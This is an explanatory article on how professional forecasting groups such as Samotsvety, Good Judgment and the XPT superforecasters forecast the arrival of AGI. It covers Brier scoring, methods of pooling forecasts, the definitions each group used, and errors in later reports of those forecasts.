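# AGI timeline forecasts by professional superforecaster teams

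## Who are professional forecasters, and how is their accuracy measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but researchers, company heads and commentators have published predicted dates, as have several groups of professional forecasters since 2022. Professional forecasters assign numerical probabilities to future events and have a measured record of doing it well. They earned that record on questions about elections, wars, oil prices and similar matters, each of which had a definite answer by a set date. The most accurate forecasters are called "superforecasters".

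### The tournament that produced the superforecasters

The name "superforecaster" comes from a contest run by IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2015 it funded five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining probabilities from crowds. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the next year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Thousands of volunteers gave the project over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

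At the end of each year the project selected the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. In the second year there were five such teams of 12 people. The experts whom the project had consulted disagreed about whether this would work. If the superforecasters' good first year was mostly luck, their accuracy would fall back towards the average in the second. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reported no such decline, and the superforecasters' averaged forecasts in Year 2 beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for Year 4. About 70% of superforecasters kept the title into the next year, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

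Talent only partly explains the superforecasters' accuracy. They were also given able teammates and a flattering label, and Tetlock and colleagues left open how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label. Still, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which draws on two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, also describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. Mellers and colleagues found that the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast.

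### The Brier score

IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better.

A forecaster who gives 80% to an election win that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question. If she also gives 30% to a ceasefire that does not happen, she scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Her Brier score is the average of the two, 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Someone who gives 99% to an event that does not happen gets 0.98 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1.

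A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.25.

Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and they are easy to confuse. The IARPA version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question. Mellers and colleagues mix them up in their own worked example, a 60% forecast that Syria's president would stay in office. Their formula gives 0.32, but they print 0.16. On the doubled scale, AI Impacts gives 0.53 for random guessing and 0.14 for the best superforecaster in the second year. Halved, 0.14 becomes 0.07, which is about what a person would get by missing by 26 percentage points every time. That is very good for world politics, though far from perfect.

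Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so a forecaster who answers only easy questions will look highly skilled. For this reason, people usually compare a forecaster's score with those of others, and a lead over the crowd is better evidence of skill than the score alone.

### The groups that have forecast AGI

Tetlock later co-founded Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts. According to the company's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, it has a network of nearly 200 professionals. The first came from the IARPA contest. Newer ones come from Good Judgment Open, a public site with more than 100,000 users, where the company invites top performers to qualify based on accuracy, quality and other factors.

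Samotsvety is much smaller. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a team on the forecasting platform INFER, then called CSET-Foretell, and later invited others with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. Some strong forecasters joined through friends, and Lifland acknowledges that this makes the group lean further towards effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and in which worry about AI is common) than it otherwise would. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the team a relative score of −3.259 on INFER in 2021, where lower is better, against −0.889 for the runner-up. Yagudin's Brier score on Good Judgment Open was 0.185, against a median of 0.275. But only the three founders were on the tournament team, and a wider circle made the group's AGI forecasts.

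The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruits superforecasters, based on their results in earlier geopolitical tournaments, to answer the same questions as subject experts. It did this in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and has done so since 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

FutureSearch builds forecasting software, and its own staff make its forecasts. The forecasts are therefore closer to an analyst's report than to a forecast by a panel whose members were chosen for their forecasting scores. Several of the forecasters previously worked at Metaculus, according to their FutureSearch biographies, including Daniel Hnyk, the head of engineering, and Nikos Bosse, who researches forecast evaluation.

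Metaculus is a public forecasting website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone with an account can take part, and users enter probabilities directly instead of trading contracts as they would on a betting market. The site takes the median of users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and calls the result the Community Prediction.

Metaculus also hires a selected team from this crowd, called the Pro Forecasters. According to its FAQ, candidates need at least 75 resolved questions, a year or more of forecasting in several subject areas, and a history of clear written reasoning. In practice, Pros have many more resolved questions than the minimum. In July 2026, Metaculus stated that every current Pro had at least 176 and that the median Pro had over 900. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) analyzed Metaculus's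 spring 2026 tournament and found the Pros only narrowly ahead of AI systems.

People disagree about whether a selected team's forecasts deserve more weight than an open crowd's. Lifland gave little weight to the Metaculus community on AI. He argued that the site's incentives favoured shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than one in five of its AI forecasters had done reading equivalent to one long report on AI risk that most of his own team had at least skimmed. He had a stake in the comparison, and admitted to bias when he ranked his team above superforecasters. On ordinary questions the crowd has done well. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* places the Community Prediction in the 99.5th percentile of entrants in a large 2023 forecasting contest. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 and a more elaborate Metaculus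 model that weighted users individually scored 0.107, so the extra selection improved accuracy very little. A small team has better members but fewer of them to cancel out each other's errors, a trade-off that *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes.

The groups also overlap. Of the 16 members Samotsvety lists, eight hold Good Judgment's superforecaster title, one worked as a data analyst at FRI and one as an analyst for Metaculus. Agreement about AGI between two of these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

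### How to read a forecast of a date

Behind a forecast of AGI's arrival stands a curve: for each year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. There are two ways to ask about it. One fixes the years and asks for probabilities ("what is the chance by 2030?"). The other fixes the probabilities and asks for years ("by when do you reach 50%?"). An invented forecaster might give these answers:

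| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2070 | 75% |
| 2100 | 85% |

Her median date is 2045, meaning she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. She is not predicting that it will arrive in that year. She also gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and a newspaper could base a headline on either number. The remaining 15% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. Because AGI might never arrive, an average date would be meaningless, but a median exists as long as the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

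On Metaculus, users draw the whole curve with sliders, and the site displays the median, the 25th and 75th percentiles and the share of probability beyond the end of the range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the LEAP panel first gave the chance of AGI before 2100 and then the year they would expect it if it came by then. The second answer yields a conditional median, which is always at least as early as the ordinary one. The forecaster in the table gives AGI an 85% chance before 2100, so her conditional median is the year her curve reaches half of that, 42.5%. Drawing a straight line between 2035 and 2045 puts this around 2042, three years before her ordinary median. The gap grows quickly for people who doubt that AGI will come this century.

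### Combining several forecasts into one

A group has to turn its members' numbers into a single figure, and the method can change the answer a good deal. The plain average of 2% and 50% is 26%. Samotsvety uses the geometric mean of odds instead. It turns each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is P = O / (1 + O).

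The same two forecasts, 2% and 50%, are odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of 1/49, which is 1/7. Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 12.5%, less than half the plain average of 26%.

The Good Judgment Project also combined forecasts as odds in the method that outperformed its others four years in a row. This method then raised the combined odds to a power estimated from past data. A power above 1 moves the forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, on the reasoning that the group together knows more than its average member. A power of 1.5 would take the 12.5% down to about 5%.

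The weakness of the odds method is its sensitivity to extreme forecasts. If one person says 0.01% and another says 50%, the geometric mean of odds is about 1%, so one very confident sceptic can pull the result far below a colleague's forecast. Samotsvety reduces this effect by dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest.

The odds method is also open to an objection in principle. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know whom to trust. If exactly one of them is right and each is equally likely to be the one, the correct probability is the plain average, 5.5%, while the odds method gives 3.2%. The odds method makes more sense when each forecaster holds a separate piece of evidence. On AGI, most forecasters have read much the same public evidence and disagree about what it means, which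 arguably favours the plain average. The tournament results do not settle the choice, because they come from questions of a different kind.

### Why nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known. Metaculus scores a forecast only after its question resolves, so it may not be able to score a forecast with a median date of 2045 until that year.

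Earlier checkpoints help very little. If one forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 1%, and it does not arrive, their scores are 0.0025 and 0.0001. That difference is trivial on a single question, though their views of the next decade may be far apart. IARPA could rank people because it had hundreds of questions on unrelated matters, whereas questions about AGI by 2027, 2030 and 2040 are closely related, and one surprise would settle them together. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay that introduces FutureSearch's approach, presents the doubt more bluntly. It quotes the analyst Ben Landau-Taylor, who cites Tetlock and two co-authors for the view that predictions of AGI's arrival are very far from meeting the conditions under which pooled forecasts are useful.

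Scoring an AGI forecast also requires deciding what counts as AGI. Metaculus once asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, but had to leave the question unscored because the text did not define ignition precisely. AGI is a much looser term. Samotsvety used a definition based on effects, supplied by the philanthropic fund that commissioned its forecast. It defines AGI as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour would. FRI's LEAP question defines AGI by ability, as a commercially available system that can, among other things, outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves by a panel vote, when more than half of the members agree that such a system exists.

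One definition of AGI could be met years before another. Software that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer might meet the LEAP panel's definition while farms, hospitals and building sites still ran on human labour and the economy had changed little. A forecaster could therefore give two very different dates for "AGI" without contradicting herself, so a date means little without its definition.

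## What did Samotsvety forecast about AGI, and how?

Samotsvety has published two group forecasts of when AGI will arrive, four months apart. In September 2022, 11 forecasters together gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. In January 2023, eight forecasters gave median dates that averaged 2041, and people usually quote this second forecast. The team defined AGI differently each time, so the definitions, rather than new views among the forecasters, may explain part of the change.

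### The September 2022 forecast

The team made its first forecast because people asked for one. Eli Lifland had reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, a book about obligations to future generations, and mentioned that almost all of Samotsvety's forecasters gave an AI takeover at least a 5% chance by 2070. He had expected them to be much more sceptical. Peter Wildeford, a reader, asked for the team's numbers. Separately, the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked the team three questions about AGI. Lifland put all five questions into a survey, and Samotsvety published the pooled answers:

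| Question | All 11 forecasters | Five not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

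Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential.

For the AGI questions, the team used the foundation's own definition, set out in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). It describes a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and AI managers run companies of AI workers. AI that transforms the world as much as that would counts as AGI, even if some jobs, such as giving emotional support, stay with humans. AI that wiped out humanity or drastically limited its future would also count, even without an economic boom. A forecaster who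 expects an AI disaster before any boom should therefore give AGI a higher probability on this definition than on a purely economic one.

Later in September 2022, the foundation's fund published its own odds for the same two dates. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance by January 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Samotsvety's forecasts were 12 and 13 percentage points higher. The fund offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved its 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45%. Samotsvety's 32% was about halfway between 20% and 45%. FTX then went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

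Before forecasting, the team spent a few weekly meetings discussing, section by section, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Lifland counted about five members as having some AI expertise, but his bar was low. He included himself based on some undergraduate research and a job applying AI to reasoning tasks. In the comments on Samotsvety's post, a superforecaster from outside the team praised the effort but said he didn't know whether members wrote down their forecasts before discussing them. Forecasters who talk first tend to make the same mistakes, and pooling their forecasts cannot cancel shared mistakes. Lifland published no reasons for the forecasts because the team lacked the time to write them up, so the 2022 numbers are hard to examine.

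### How the 2022 numbers were pooled

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question before taking the geometric mean of odds, so each main figure comes from nine people. If the published ranges run from the lowest of the 11 answers to the highest, readers can add the two dropped forecasts back and see how much the trimming changed the result.

Trimming the highest and lowest answers made no difference to the 20-year forecast. Those answers were 10% and 70%, or odds of 1 to 9 and 7 to 3, which nearly balance around the group's figure, so restoring them still gives 32%. Restoring the extremes would lower the forecast for AGI by 2100 slightly, from 73% to 72%. It would raise the TAI forecast from 81% to 84%, because the highest answer was 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1. The largest change is on the question about existential catastrophe, where restoring the answers of 4% and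 98% raises the forecast from 38% to about 42%.

The 81% for TAI assumes that no earlier catastrophe gets in the way, while the 73% for AGI does not, which helps explain why it is lower. If TAI and the foundation's AGI are about the same thing, dividing 73 by 81 gives roughly a 10% chance that a disaster, such as a nuclear war, would prevent AGI. This calculation is rough because the definitions are not identical, and it hides a lot of disagreement among the forecasters. At least one gave TAI a 99.5% chance if no catastrophe came first, yet nobody gave AGI more than 80%. That person either put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at about 20% or more, or thought the foundation's definition was harder to meet.

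Lifland calculated the separate figures for five forecasters because of concerns about in-group bias, since a team that leans towards effective altruism might simply be repeating the movement's opinions. Most of the five had hardly been involved with the movement before joining Samotsvety, although several became more involved afterwards. Their AGI forecasts differed only slightly from the whole team's, with a lower chance within 20 years (26% against 32%) and a higher chance by 2100 (77% against 73%). The gap was much wider on the risk questions, where the five put the chance of a misaligned takeover at 14%, against the team's 25%.

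Effective altruism therefore seems to have affected the team's view of how dangerous AI is more than its view of when AGI will come. But the evidence is thin. If Lifland trimmed the five forecasts as he did the 11, the 26% comes from only three people. The five had also joined the team and taken part in its discussions, so their forecasts can't show what equally good forecasters outside the group would have said.

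Individual forecasts varied widely, with one forecaster giving AGI a 10% chance within 20 years and another giving it 70%. Lifland told a reader that wide ranges are common on questions this hard, and that a narrow one might have made him suspect herding, in which forecasters drift towards each other's answers. On a few questions, he said, one or two people at each end were outliers and the rest were fairly close together. His own forecast for TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, was 80%, but he thought more reflection could move it anywhere from 60% to 90%. Misha Yagudin wrote that a recent survey of language-processing researchers had moved him somewhat away from early dates, and that new findings about scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with more computing power and data, could shift his forecast by 10%.

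### The January 2023 update

Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, was reviewing forecasts of transformative AI and asked Samotsvety for updated numbers. The team met on 21 January 2023. Three days later, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere published the results in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (2023).

This time the team defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. In a Turing test, judges talk to an AI and to some humans and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges do their best to expose the AI and the humans do their best to prove that they are human. A top-5% human is someone who can answer questions on a range of subjects better than 95% of the population. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third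 of the humans. With ten judges and six humans, for example, at least five judges would each have to rate the AI above at least two of the humans.

This test is much harder than fooling someone in a casual chat, because the judges can ask about anything, look for characteristic AI mistakes, and compare the AI with a well-informed person who can consult specialists.

The team admitted that the definition was imperfect, because judges might still spot an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. It told forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" and not to worry about odd edge cases. A commenter, aogara, argued that an AI could transform the economy without passing the test, or pass it and change little because regulation kept it out of use or it cost more than human workers. He suggested forecasting something measurable instead, such as economic growth or the first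 year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year's figure. Nuño Sempere objected to using GDP because it misses much of the value that things like Wikipedia create. Yagudin answered that reading the definition in spirit should take care of the edge cases.

aogara was not fully persuaded. He thought people imagine AGI as a single thing when different abilities could arrive at very different times. The "in spirit" instruction does make this problem harder to see. It stops forecasters from wasting effort on technicalities, but each of them then has to decide what the spirit of the definition is. Two forecasters with the same expectations about AI could give different dates because one was thinking of a convincing conversationalist and the other of a replacement for most office workers.

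### The eight forecasts

The team published each person's answers under a label from F1 to F9, with no F2. Each forecaster gave the probability of AGI by each of three fixed years, and the years by which their probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | no date |
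| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | no date |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Plain average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% | – | – | – |

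The 2030 figure is easy to check. The eight probabilities, converted to odds, are 0.64, 0.39, 0.35, 0.54, 0.67, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.30. Multiplied together they come to about 0.00115, and the eighth root of that is 0.43. Converting back:

P = 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) = 0.30

The plain average is 30.5%, which the team rounded up to 31%. The two methods give similar results because the eight answers all fall between 20% and 40%. Dropping the highest and lowest, as Lifland did in 2022, would also have given 30%.

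The published median of 2041 is the plain average of eight individual medians, which are 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 (F8) and 2060 (F9). Without F8 and F9, the average would be 2037. The middle value of all eight is 2038, which better reflects what a typical member of the team expected.

The best summary of the group's combined forecast is the year its pooled probability of AGI reaches 50%. That probability is 30% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and a straight line between the two reaches 50% in about 2042. The individual forecasts mostly rise faster in the earlier years, so the pooled probability probably reaches 50% slightly sooner. The published date of 2041 is therefore reasonable for the group, although averaging the individual medians is not a reliable way to find such a date.

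The team also listed a geometric mean of the dates, which again came to 2041. This adds almost nothing, because the team applied it to the calendar years. The numbers 2034 and 2060 differ by only about 1%, so their geometric mean is nearly the same as their average. Using the waiting times would be more informative. From 2023, F1 expected to wait 11 years and F9 expected to wait 37. The geometric mean of all eight waits is 17 years, which gives 2040. EdoArad, another commenter, explained that this way of averaging makes sense because a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other, so if the true wait is 20 years, guesses of 10 and 40 are equally bad.

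The 2164 date for a 90% chance of AGI is the weakest number in the table because it averages only six of the eight forecasters. The other two, F1 and F6, gave no date because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%, since a catastrophe might prevent it, according to the table's footnotes (Samotsvety, 2023). F6 was thinking of disasters other than misaligned AI, and noted that more advanced AI could make these more likely, for instance if militaries used it in the command of nuclear weapons. If F1 and F6 are counted as answering "never", the median of all eight forecasts is 2225.

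The published uncertainty ranges are also easy to misread. The 95% range for the median date, 2024 to 2059, describes how much the eight forecasters' medians differed, not when the team was 95% sure AGI would arrive. The team calculated each range by taking the average of the eight answers and adding and subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. This produces a symmetrical range, which does not suit answers that bunch together at one end and trail off at the other. The range for the median date starts in 2024, although nobody's median was earlier than 2034, and the 95% range for the 90% date starts in 2008, 15 years before the forecast.

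Some of the individual answers are strange too. F1 put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2028 and 39% by 2030, a rise of 29 percentage points in about two years, but only 11 points higher four years later, at 50%. F1 may have expected a breakthrough around 2029, or may have answered the probability questions and the date questions in different frames of mind. The post gives no reasons for individual forecasts.

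### Why the forecast moved

Samotsvety's 2022 group gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, and its 2023 group gave it roughly 50%. The probability of AGI by 2100 rose less, from 73% to 81%. Yagudin and his co-authors described the 2022 numbers as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for the 2100 forecast, but Epoch AI described the change better when it called the new timelines significantly shorter.

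The team gave several reasons for the change. Its forecasters had spent more time thinking, including about whether they were mostly hearing arguments from people who already expected AGI soon. They had used the latest AI systems a good deal and watched other people build applications with them. Microsoft was also in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

The most important reason was probably a change in method. Some members still gave substantial weight to the outside view, here meaning cautious estimates based on how long AI researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, such as those from Laplace's rule. But the group as a whole had moved towards the inside view, which meant thinking through the coming years one by one and asking how fast AI would improve in each, how likely a slowdown was, and whether China and Taiwan might go to war. Epoch also thought this shift explained much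 of the change, and its review found that inside-view models generally gave earlier dates.

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, so a war there could hold back AI for years. The team said its 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade the island. Without such a conflict, it thought AGI by 2030 would be "roughly 20% more likely", though it was very unsure of this. If that means a fifth more likely, the average of 30.5% would rise to about 37%.

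The 2030 forecast therefore depended partly on how likely the team thought a conflict in the Taiwan Strait was, which can be roughly inferred from this caveat. If a conflict would make AGI by 2030 impossible, the chance of one would have to be about 17% to lower the forecast from 37% to 30.5%. If a conflict would only halve the chance of AGI, it would have to be about 33% likely. If "20%" meant 20 percentage points instead, the chance of a conflict would have to be at least 40%, which seems too high for geopolitical forecasters to have mentioned only in a footnote.

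None of these reasons accounts for the new definition, which could have pushed the dates in either direction. A convincing conversational AI might arrive well before AI transforms the economy, which would make the new definition easier to meet and the dates earlier for that reason alone. But the team worried that judges could still identify an AI after it had become enormously valuable. If so, the new definition is harder to meet, and the forecasters' views moved more than their dates did. A 2023 forecast using the 2022 definition would have shown the effect, but nobody published one.

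Other differences between the rounds were smaller. Eight of the ten people credited in 2023 had also taken part in 2022, and the team called the two groups very similar. The change from trimmed to untrimmed pooling hardly affected the 2030 figure, as the calculation above shows. In 2022 nobody put the probability of AGI by 2100 above 80%, but in 2023 three of the eight forecasters did, which is one sign that opinions changed or that the new question was easier.

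The team warned that its record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months, and that members who found AI interesting or important might have been more likely to take part. In 2022, Lifland had tested for a related bias by separating out the five less committed members. The 2023 post has no such breakdown, and readers can't make one because its labels are anonymous.

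Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, asked Yagudin and colleagues whether they were also making short-term AI forecasts, which would help people judge the long-term ones. Yagudin replied that he had recorded some loose expectations about the next generation of language models and had encouraged others in the group to do the same, but did not plan to publish his on the forum.

### Mistakes in later accounts of the forecast

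Several websites wrongly date Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast to January 2026. The most prominent is AIMultiple, a technology research site. In *AGI/Singularity*, the site's long list of AGI predictions, Dilmegani wrote that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their predictions in January 2026 and gave 2026, 2041 and 2164 as the dates by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The dates, the number of forecasters and the 2022 forecast used for comparison are all the same as in the January 2023 forecast. The mistake appears in the February 2026 edition and in a later one that includes prediction-market figures from August. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) repeats the wrong date and treats the numbers as part of a rapid recent shift towards earlier forecasts.

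The three-year error changes what the forecast means. Giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 would be a bold claim in January 2026, but the forecasters were looking three years ahead. The wrong date also falsely suggests that the team kept its median at 2041 after three more years of rapid AI progress, which would be striking evidence for later dates. AIMultiple further overstates the short-term claim by reporting a 10% probability of AGI "in 2026", whereas the forecasters gave 10% to AGI arriving at any time up to the end of that year.

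There is a smaller discrepancy in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article by Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI. The article gives Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 as about 28%, as did the original version from March 2025, but Samotsvety's post gives 30% or 31%. The 28% almost certainly comes from Epoch's review, which used the same eight forecasts but processed them differently.

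David Atkinson, who co-wrote the review, explained the method in a comment on the Samotsvety post. He fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's six answers, then combined the eight curves using the geometric mean of odds. The combined forecast was a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, about 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043.

Smoothing explains the differences. A curve with two parameters cannot pass exactly through six answers. For example, it cannot follow F1's jump from 10% to 39% and the slower rise afterwards. Atkinson's combined curve also reaches 10% in 2024, a year before any of the eight forecasters did. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, but F1 and F6 thought there was at least a 10% chance that AGI would never arrive. This probably explains much of the gap between Epoch's 89% by 2100 and the team's own 81% or 82%.

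Both versions are legitimate. Epoch needed complete curves to compare forecasts for different years, while the team's figures are closer to what its members wrote. Anyone quoting the 28% should credit Epoch's calculation. Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety's forecast more weight than any other judgement-based forecast in their review, 0.40 out of a total of 1.

The 80,000 Hours article has a more serious problem with the definition of AGI. According to its summary table, Samotsvety used the same four-part definition as the Metaculus question it discusses, which includes robotic skills. Yagudin and his co-authors did build on a Metaculus question, but they defined AGI by the adversarial Turing test alone, which an AI could pass without being able to control a robot. Since robotics has lagged behind other areas of AI, forecasters might well have given later dates for the four-part version. The article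 compares Samotsvety's early dates with the much later ones from a 2022 panel of superforecasters, and some of that difference may come from the definitions.

Samotsvety does not appear to have published another group forecast of AGI since January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4. 80,000 Hours updated its article with Metaculus figures from February 2026, but the article still uses the 2023 forecast for Samotsvety and cites Lifland's separate work for anything more recent.

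## What dates did other superforecaster panels give in 2022?

Two other superforecaster panels forecast AGI at about the same time as Samotsvety, and both expected it later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an AI that could pass four demanding tests. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. They began in September 2022 but made their final updates in May 2023.

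### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Most of the tournament was about catastrophes, and the participants forecast AGI alongside dozens of other questions.

The forecasters worked through four stages, forecasting alone and in teams, and revised their numbers as they read one another's reasons. Each team summarised its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good summaries. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

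The organisers could not pay people for accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments work badly for such questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. If the experts' median for an event is 46%, a superforecaster who predicted that the experts would say 40% scores better than one who predicted 20%. The hope is that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right answer yourself. But the scoring doesn't penalise a mistake that everyone shares, and a participant can also score well just by knowing that AI experts tend to expect AGI early.

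The tournament was also meant to test whether participants could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially moved the other side in four months of discussion. One participant commented that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup. Another, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. A commenter on the same page put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

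However, Hadshar (2023) reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the two AGI questions shrank by about 40% during the tournament. The AI experts' answers spread further apart, but there were so few experts that one or two could have caused this.

### The XPT's AGI forecasts

One of the two questions asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. A tournament question needs a definite answer and there is no agreed test for AGI, so naming a judge avoided a definition that might turn out to be too loose or too strict. But participants then had to forecast Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters who gave high probabilities for that year probably did not take the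 question literally.

The other question asked when the first publicly known system would meet all of four criteria:

- reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answering questions well across many fields of expertise
- doing well on interview-level programming problems
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

The tournament called this "advanced AI". The criteria do not include any physical skills.

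| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

These figures are medians of small groups. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question for each year, but only five AI experts did. Nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI. The gap between superforecasters and experts as a whole is better supported than the AI experts' exact figures.

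The superforecasters were also very unsure about the date. Their median answers gave advanced AI a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. For the Bostrom question, linear interpolation between their figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% chance by about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. So they seem to have thought that an AI could pass all four tests well before Bostrom would call it AGI.

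In the teams' written summaries, those who expected AGI sooner pointed to the impressive language models of the time and to scaling laws that might continue to hold. They also thought that war could set off an AI arms race. Some noted that recent progress had beaten predictions and that people who had spent a long time on the question tended to expect AGI earlier. Others answered that these arguments relied too much on a few recent years, and that scaling might stop working, in which case AI would need new breakthroughs. One of the stranger arguments for a late date was that we may live in a simulation in which building AGI is impossible.

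### The date from Cotra's model

Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The model produced a date of about 2080, which nobody had forecast. This was later than the 2060 date the superforecasters gave when asked directly.

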